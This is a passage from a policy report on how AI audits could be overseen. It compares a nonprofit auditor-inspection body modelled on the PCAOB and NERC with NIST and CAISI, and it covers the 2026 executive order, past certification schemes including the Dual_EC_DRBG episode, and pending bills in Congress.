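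However, the nonprofit would not need 30 experts on frontier models. An experienced financial inspector can tell whether an auditor kept proper records, chose samples independently and considered contrary evidence. Technical specialists could join for particular cases. Raji and colleagues would also open accreditation to law firms, journalists and public interest groups. These groups would ask different questions, although most would need technical partners to audit a frontier model.

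A nonprofit that oversees auditors cannot supply the missing criteria for AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) critiqued OpenAI's plan for federal regulation and found that it specified how to override state laws in much more detail than how to measure risks, where to set limits or who would do the assessments. Most of what the proposed system needed did not exist yet.

The body could do useful work in the meantime. Manheim and colleagues point out that a financial audit can correctly show that a company owes more than it owns. The company may be insolvent, but it has not failed the audit, because the audit's purpose was to establish the facts. An AI auditor can likewise establish what data a company used for training or whether it ran the tests it described. The oversight body can check how the auditor reached those conclusions, while lawmakers decide what the company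 should be allowed to do.

The body could handle fast change more easily if a government approved only the lasting rules and let it update its technical guidance without approval. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a company's testing and monitoring process instead of one version of a model. Certificates would then last longer, but a company with a good process can still approve a dangerous model.

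The objection with the weakest reply is that industry could capture the board. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would not by itself prevent this. NERC's standards normally need the support of two-thirds of a weighted industry vote, so the companies that must follow a rule have a large say in whether it is adopted. FINRA's public board members outnumber its industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

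The body could require its members to give up financial ties to AI companies and auditors, and make them wait before taking a job with either. It should also publish how many of its inspectors' proposed findings the board removes. Outsiders might then notice if the board was protecting someone, which they cannot do with the PCAOB. A government can capture the body too, as the SEC's repeated replacement of the PCAOB's board suggests. Separate approval by several governments would reduce that risk outside the United States, but not within it.

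The last difference is that a bad AI audit could harm people who never used the product, while a bad financial audit mainly harms people who chose to invest and can sometimes recover their money in court. Compensation would be little help after a deadly epidemic. PCAOB inspectors normally examine an audit only after the auditor has signed it. The AI body should therefore follow some of the most important audits while they are under way, and check beforehand that the auditor has enough time and access. Different staff should inspect the finished audit, because people who approved the plan might be reluctant to criticise it.

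This difference also affects who should govern the body. Investors have organisations that lobby the PCAOB, but people who might suffer from a cyberattack have no obvious representative. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and protect some funding for work on privacy and other rights. A few such seats would give the body members with a reason to object when the companies and auditors agreed too easily, though they would not make it democratic.

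### What it could do before any law

A group of auditors, researchers and investors could set up the nonprofit now. It could write a standard, invite audit firms to follow it, and accredit those that agreed to inspections. Its powers would come from contracts. When one of the six companies hires its auditor, the contract could require the auditor to keep a complete file and let the nonprofit's inspectors read it under a confidentiality agreement. The companies could add this clause now at almost no cost, even if the nonprofit did not open for another year.

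Brundage and colleagues also suggest publishing reports at least every three months on how many audits existing firms could do and how good their work is. The reports would cover whether audits disclosed enough for another team with the same access to repeat them, and whether auditors who saw the same evidence reached similar conclusions. Philanthropists, insurers and investors could pay for this research, so it could start before there is a levy on AI companies.

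Customers and insurers could give the accreditation some force. A hospital could refuse to buy an AI system that lacks an accredited audit, and an insurer could charge more to cover such a system. A government could also require an accredited audit for its own purchases, which may not require a new law. This would have little effect on a company that sells nothing to such customers. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritized outside sales.

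The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and the evaluation group Transluce, already has a standard for evaluators. It could help to draft the nonprofit's standard, as long as a separate board controlled inspections and discipline. If the same organisations wrote the rules, did the audits and inspected one another, they would recreate the peer review system that failed to catch Arthur Andersen.

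Without a law, a company could hire an auditor outside the scheme, and an expelled auditor could keep working. An AI company could refuse to show inspectors evidence, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's public report. The nonprofit would also find it harder to promise secrecy, because federal law protects the PCAOB's inspection files from use in private lawsuits but would not protect a voluntary body's. A court could order the nonprofit to hand over its files, so companies and auditors might tell inspectors less.

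NERC spent decades in a similar position. The electricity industry created it in 1968 after a large blackout, and it wrote voluntary standards for companies. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine them. Congress authorised compulsory standards in 2005.

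The earlier voluntary work was still useful because NERC already had rules that the government could examine and adopt. In March 2007 the federal energy regulator approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, and those 83 became compulsory that June.

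## What could NIST do, and what could it not?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could, without a new law, write methods for testing AI models and accredit the laboratories that use them. It could not compel audits or fine auditors for bad ones. NIST already does similar work for encryption products and voting machines, but other parts of the government make that testing compulsory. CAISI, its AI centre, has tested dozens of models, but as of November 2026 it had no permanent head and its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

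### A standards agency in the Commerce Department

Congress created NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to maintain the country's official weights and measures. It now runs atomic clocks and sells reference samples, including jars of peanut butter whose composition it has measured precisely. A food laboratory can test the peanut butter to check whether its own instruments are accurate. If they are not, NIST cannot punish the laboratory, because it does not regulate companies.

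NIST's guidance becomes binding when a government body with more power adopts it. Federal agencies must by law follow NIST's information-processing standards once the Commerce Secretary approves them. The Pentagon writes NIST's security requirements into contracts with companies that handle sensitive information, and since November 2025 it has been phasing in compliance checks, some of them done by outside assessors. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a legal defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

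An AI auditing standard could become a requirement in the same ways. For instance, a government department could refuse to buy a model without an audit that followed NIST's methods. But most of NIST's AI guidance began as advice, and good advice can be too vague to serve as a rule.

### Criteria for companies, and methods for auditors

NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), is closer to a set of criteria than to an auditing standard. It lists 72 outcomes for organisations to aim for, in four groups called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One is that a developer should measure a system's performance under conditions similar to those of its real use and document the results. An auditor could check whether the developer had done this, but the framework sets no minimum score. It also recommends that assessments involve people other than the system's main developers,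 though these can be the company's own experts.

A draft guide from January 2025 on the misuse of powerful models is more specific. It also suggests criteria, such as that developers estimate a model's dangerous abilities before they build it and plan how to protect it from theft.

NIST's January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmark tests would be more useful to an auditor. It covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results, but not interviews, company records or the auditor's independence.

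NIST has already solved part of this problem in computer security, where it publishes lists of the controls an organisation should have, each with a companion document explaining how an assessor should check them. The assessor can examine records, interview staff or test the control directly, at a basic, focused or comprehensive level. If the control is that former employees lose access to the system, an assessor might read the policy, ask the manager how it works, and try some former employees' accounts. NIST could write a similar companion for AI, but it would first need criteria as definite as "former employees lose access".

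### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and made it the AI industry's main contact in the government. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

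The three companies in that title joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and auditors need such versions too. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

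CAISI evaluates models, mostly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It does not give an opinion on whether a company's risk report is accurate or whether its staff follow its safety policy. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer can stop cooperating.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. The White House forced him out three days after he started, partly over his past at Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report that Slashdot (2026) summarised. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned three months later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

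By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the bills in Congress and many journalists still use the name CAISI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), from the same Associated Press investigation, describes the centre as "tiny" and says it had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders could argue about its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 because the centre published the results.

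### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he worried it would slow American companies down (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). That version allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

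The order gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers after consulting other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who was added in the final version, according to BGR. NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, also helps with benchmarks, but the NSA runs the classified ones (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still expected the scheme to draw on CAISI, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there (*Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

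The order rules out compulsory licensing (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute still thought the NSA director had too much discretion and told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The test questions need to stay secret, but there seems to be less reason to hide the rules about access, timing and reporting. Unless those rules are published, outside auditors can't follow them and customers can't judge what a favourable test result is worth.

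### Two schemes that use outside testers

NIST has worked with private testers for decades. For example, it runs a programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency that certifies cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data, such as a chip in a bank's server or software in a phone. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must generally buy modules certified by this programme.

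The manufacturer hires one of roughly 20 accredited laboratories. The laboratory tests the module against a published list of requirements and sends a report to the programme, whose staff review it, ask questions and issue the certificate. A laboratory may not test a module if it designed any part of the module or has a financial stake in it. Desai wants the same rule for AI auditors.

Congress set up a similar scheme for voting machines in 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000. NIST's director chairs the committee that drafts the guidelines, but a separate agency, the Election Assistance Commission, makes the decisions. The commission has four members, at most two from each party, and needs three votes to act.

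| | Cryptographic modules | Voting systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | NIST, relying largely on an international standard; the Commerce Secretary approves it | A committee led by NIST's director drafts it; the Election Assistance Commission adopts it |
| Who accredits the laboratories | NIST's accreditation programme | The Commission, after NIST has assessed them |
| Who tests | A private laboratory that the manufacturer chooses and pays | A private laboratory that the manufacturer chooses and pays |
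| Who certifies | NIST and the Canadian agency | The Commission |
| Who makes it compulsory | Federal law, for federal agencies | States, if they choose to |

The cryptographic scheme finds real faults. In an early count of 164 modules, the laboratories found security flaws in about half during testing, and manufacturers could fix them before the certificate was issued. Manufacturers had little to gain from hiding these flaws, because they needed the certificate and the programme reviewed every report.

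The voting scheme shows why someone must check the testers. Ciber, a laboratory in Alabama, had tested most of the country's electronic voting machines under an older arrangement. When the Commission examined it in 2006, Ciber could not document that it had done all the required tests, and the Commission temporarily refused to accredit it. The public learned of this only in January 2007, after an election in which many people had voted on machines Ciber had tested.

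Party politics has also slowed the voting guidelines. The Commission had too few members to vote from the end of 2010 until January 2015, so it did not adopt a revision drafted in 2009 until March 2015. It adopted a complete rewrite in 2021, and the first machine to meet the new version received its certificate in 2025.

Both schemes test a product against a list. They do not cover whether the manufacturer is honest and well run, which an audit of an AI company would have to examine.

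### The queue for certificates

By 2023, manufacturers of cryptographic modules often waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory had finished its work. NIST's staff read every report and could not keep up with the laboratories. Suppose reviewers can finish 300 reports a year but receive 400. After three years, 300 reports are waiting, and a new one has to wait a year. In 2024 NIST began to issue some interim certificates after a lighter review. These are valid for two years instead of the usual five.

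The delay can make products less safe. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw in a certified module, the certificate does not cover the new version until the programme has processed the change. Until then, a federal agency may have to choose between the certified version with a known flaw and the repaired version without a certificate.

An AI scheme would involve fewer reports, but each would be far more complicated, and companies change their models often. If a certificate took a year to issue, the model it described would usually be out of date. One solution is to let accredited auditors publish their conclusions without waiting for approval and to inspect their work afterwards, as happens in financial auditing. However, a bad audit may then mislead people before an inspector finds it.

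### A standard with a possible back door

In 2006 NIST published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. Someone who can predict the random numbers can often work out the secret keys and read the encrypted messages.

The method uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by s, drops 16 bits of the result and outputs the rest as random bits. It also multiplies P by s to get its next secret number.

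P is a multiple of Q, so P = eQ for some number e. Whoever chose the points could have chosen them in a way that let them know e. Anyone who knows e can take the output, try the 65,536 (2^16) possible values of the missing bits and recover sQ. Multiplying this by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which yields the next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard and become its "sole editor". NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later withdrew it. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew e, and nobody outside the agency has proved it.

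The laboratories could not have protected users from the suspected weakness. A manufacturer that used the method had to use NIST's published points to get a certificate, so an accurate test confirmed that the product contained the suspected weakness. A version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption package, also passed the official tests even though a bug prevented the method from working at all in practice.

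An outside committee that reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to build its own expertise and rely less on the NSA, but the June 2026 order makes AI testing depend on the NSA again. Researchers found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method, and nobody outside government can study a classified AI benchmark that way. Publishing how a test works and how its designers checked it, while keeping the questions secret, would partly remedy this.

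### What the bills in Congress would do

Members of Congress disagree about whether CAISI should become a regulator, stay a voluntary testing centre or give way to a new office.

| Proposal | Body in charge | Who examines the companies | Power over models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, as rewritten in June | A centre inside NIST | The centre, by voluntary agreement | None | Draft amendment dated 22 June |
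| FRONTIER Act | A new office in the Commerce Department | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders to stop or restrict a model | July version sent to House committees; revised version released since |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Private organisations | Approval required before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and power to block a release | Discussion draft |

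H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a secure basis in law and $20 million a year, but no power to regulate (House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, 2026). The $20 million is about an eighteenth of the PCAOB's budget. The amendment also bars any government from using information a company gives CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. Companies would probably share more as a result, but if CAISI found from a company's own files that a model was dangerous, no regulator could act on that information.

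The FRONTIER Act began as a much larger draft in June, which would have had CAISI license the private organisations that audit AI companies (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) and given it $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The version introduced in July gives this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It doesn't mention CAISI, and it drops both the funding and the special authority to pay technical experts more, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The new office would still have only 180 days to write its main rules.

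The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two outside checks in the July bill. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had complied with their own safety framework. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess their safeguards continuously, and that organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time.

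That organisation would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Two competent organisations could examine the same evidence and disagree, because one thinks a new medicine justifies a small risk of an epidemic and the other does not. The Under Secretary could reduce such disagreement by setting more specific requirements. The bill also requires a yearly study of whether the licensed organisations remain independent of the AI industry, a sensible precaution in such a small market.

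*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the current versions of the three main proposals. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence for each advanced model. SAFE AI would change CAISI the most, because it could limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a certain amount of human oversight. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

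Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind SAFE AI, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would do the testing, so companies could not choose a lenient auditor. But the same department would set the rules, run the tests and decide what to block, so someone else would have to check its work.

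None of these proposals is law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### NIST compared with a nonprofit

Neither NIST nor a new nonprofit could compel anyone today. NIST could gain some legal force more easily, because agencies and legislators already know how to adopt its documents. A nonprofit would need contracts, or a law that put it under a government supervisor. But the power to punish would change NIST's relationship with the companies, which now give it access to unreleased models partly because it cannot fine them. A nonprofit that only inspected auditors could be strict without risking that cooperation.

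NIST's speed depends on the kind of document. It published its main guidance on generative AI in July 2024, nine months after President Biden asked for it, but replacing its 2001 standard on cryptographic modules took from 2005 to 2019. A nonprofit would not necessarily be faster. The PCAOB, which is one, adopted its auditing standard AS 1000 about 14 months after proposing it. Either kind of body could issue technical advice faster than binding rules.

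A nonprofit could offer better pay than NIST. Most federal specialists earn less than $200,000 a year, and H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, just under $300,000. AI companies pay their best researchers far more. However, a government supervisor can limit a nonprofit's salaries too. The SEC cut the PCAOB chair's pay from about $673,000 to roughly $323,000.

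NIST has a clear advantage over a nonprofit in work that involves classified information. CAISI can test models in secure facilities and consult intelligence agencies about what attackers can do. A nonprofit's staff can get security clearances, but a government agency has to sponsor them and can stop doing so. Access to classified information matters most when testing whether a model could help someone make biological or cyber weapons. An inspector checking whether an auditor kept proper records would seldom need a clearance.

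NIST has a poor recent record on political pressure. In July 2025 the administration used its AI plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The White House then removed CAISI's head within a week and brought the centre's staff closer to its own offices. A president is entitled to direct the executive branch, and elected officials should have a say in which risks matter. The danger is that they could also influence whether a particular company passes a test. A nonprofit under government supervision, such as the PCAOB, has a similar weakness, though an AI nonprofit's board need not be appointed the way the PCAOB's is.

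Industry has less financial influence over NIST, which gets most of its money from Congress, than over a nonprofit that might depend on six companies. But CAISI needs those companies' permission to test their models, and it recruits from the same small group of experts as they do. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at CAISI, has joined its board. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also give officials a reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer.

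A nonprofit could be much closer to industry than that. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. If the AI companies ran it, they would write the rules for their own examination, much as the accounting profession did before Enron.

### Dividing the work

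NIST could write test methods and accredit the laboratories that run them, while a nonprofit could write the rules for auditors' conduct and inspect finished audits. NIST's accreditation programme can already set up a scheme for a new kind of laboratory if a government agency or private organisation asks for one.

Suppose an auditor is measuring how often a model helps with dangerous requests. NIST's method might require at least 1,000 requests and a record of every attempt. NIST's assessors would visit the auditor's laboratory, perhaps every two years, to check that its staff could use the method properly. They would probably not notice if the laboratory later used only 50 requests for one client. The nonprofit's inspector would discover this by reading the file for that audit, and would also see whether the auditor had advised the company it was auditing or let the company rewrite the conclusion.

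NIST could also make reference models for testing AI auditors, much as it makes reference peanut butter for testing food laboratories. It could train ten models, plant a known weakness in some of them and send all ten to each laboratory without revealing which had the weakness. A laboratory that guessed at random would get at least eight right only about 5% of the time. Its mistakes would show whether it tended to miss real problems or report false ones. Inspectors can rarely learn this from real audits because nobody knows the right answer. However, planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, and laboratories may learn to recognise NIST's models.

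Accreditation suits repeatable tests much better than judgements about a company. Two laboratories should get similar scores from the same model, but two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a safety team has enough influence over the chief executive. The nonprofit alone would have to oversee most of the work that involves such judgements.

This division of work is vulnerable to a bad method. If NIST's method is out of date, a laboratory can follow it exactly, satisfy NIST's assessors, pass the nonprofit's inspection and still clear a dangerous model. Manufacturers who used Dual_EC_DRBG were in much the same position. The rules should therefore let an auditor depart from NIST's method if the report explains why. The nonprofit should publish any fault its inspectors find in a method, and NIST should have to respond within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days.

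CAISI's own testing also creates a conflict of interest for NIST. If CAISI had found a model safe and an accredited laboratory then reported a danger, NIST would have a reason to doubt the laboratory rather than itself. The accreditation staff should work separately from CAISI, and a laboratory should be able to appeal to someone outside NIST.

A single regulator, as in the FRONTIER Act, would avoid some of these gaps, because one office would be responsible for both the test methods and the auditors. But a White House that wanted a friendlier result could get it by pressuring that office. If the work were divided, the nonprofit could keep inspecting auditors if NIST's leadership changed, and could accept test methods from another source, such as the UK AI Security Institute, if NIST stopped publishing its own.
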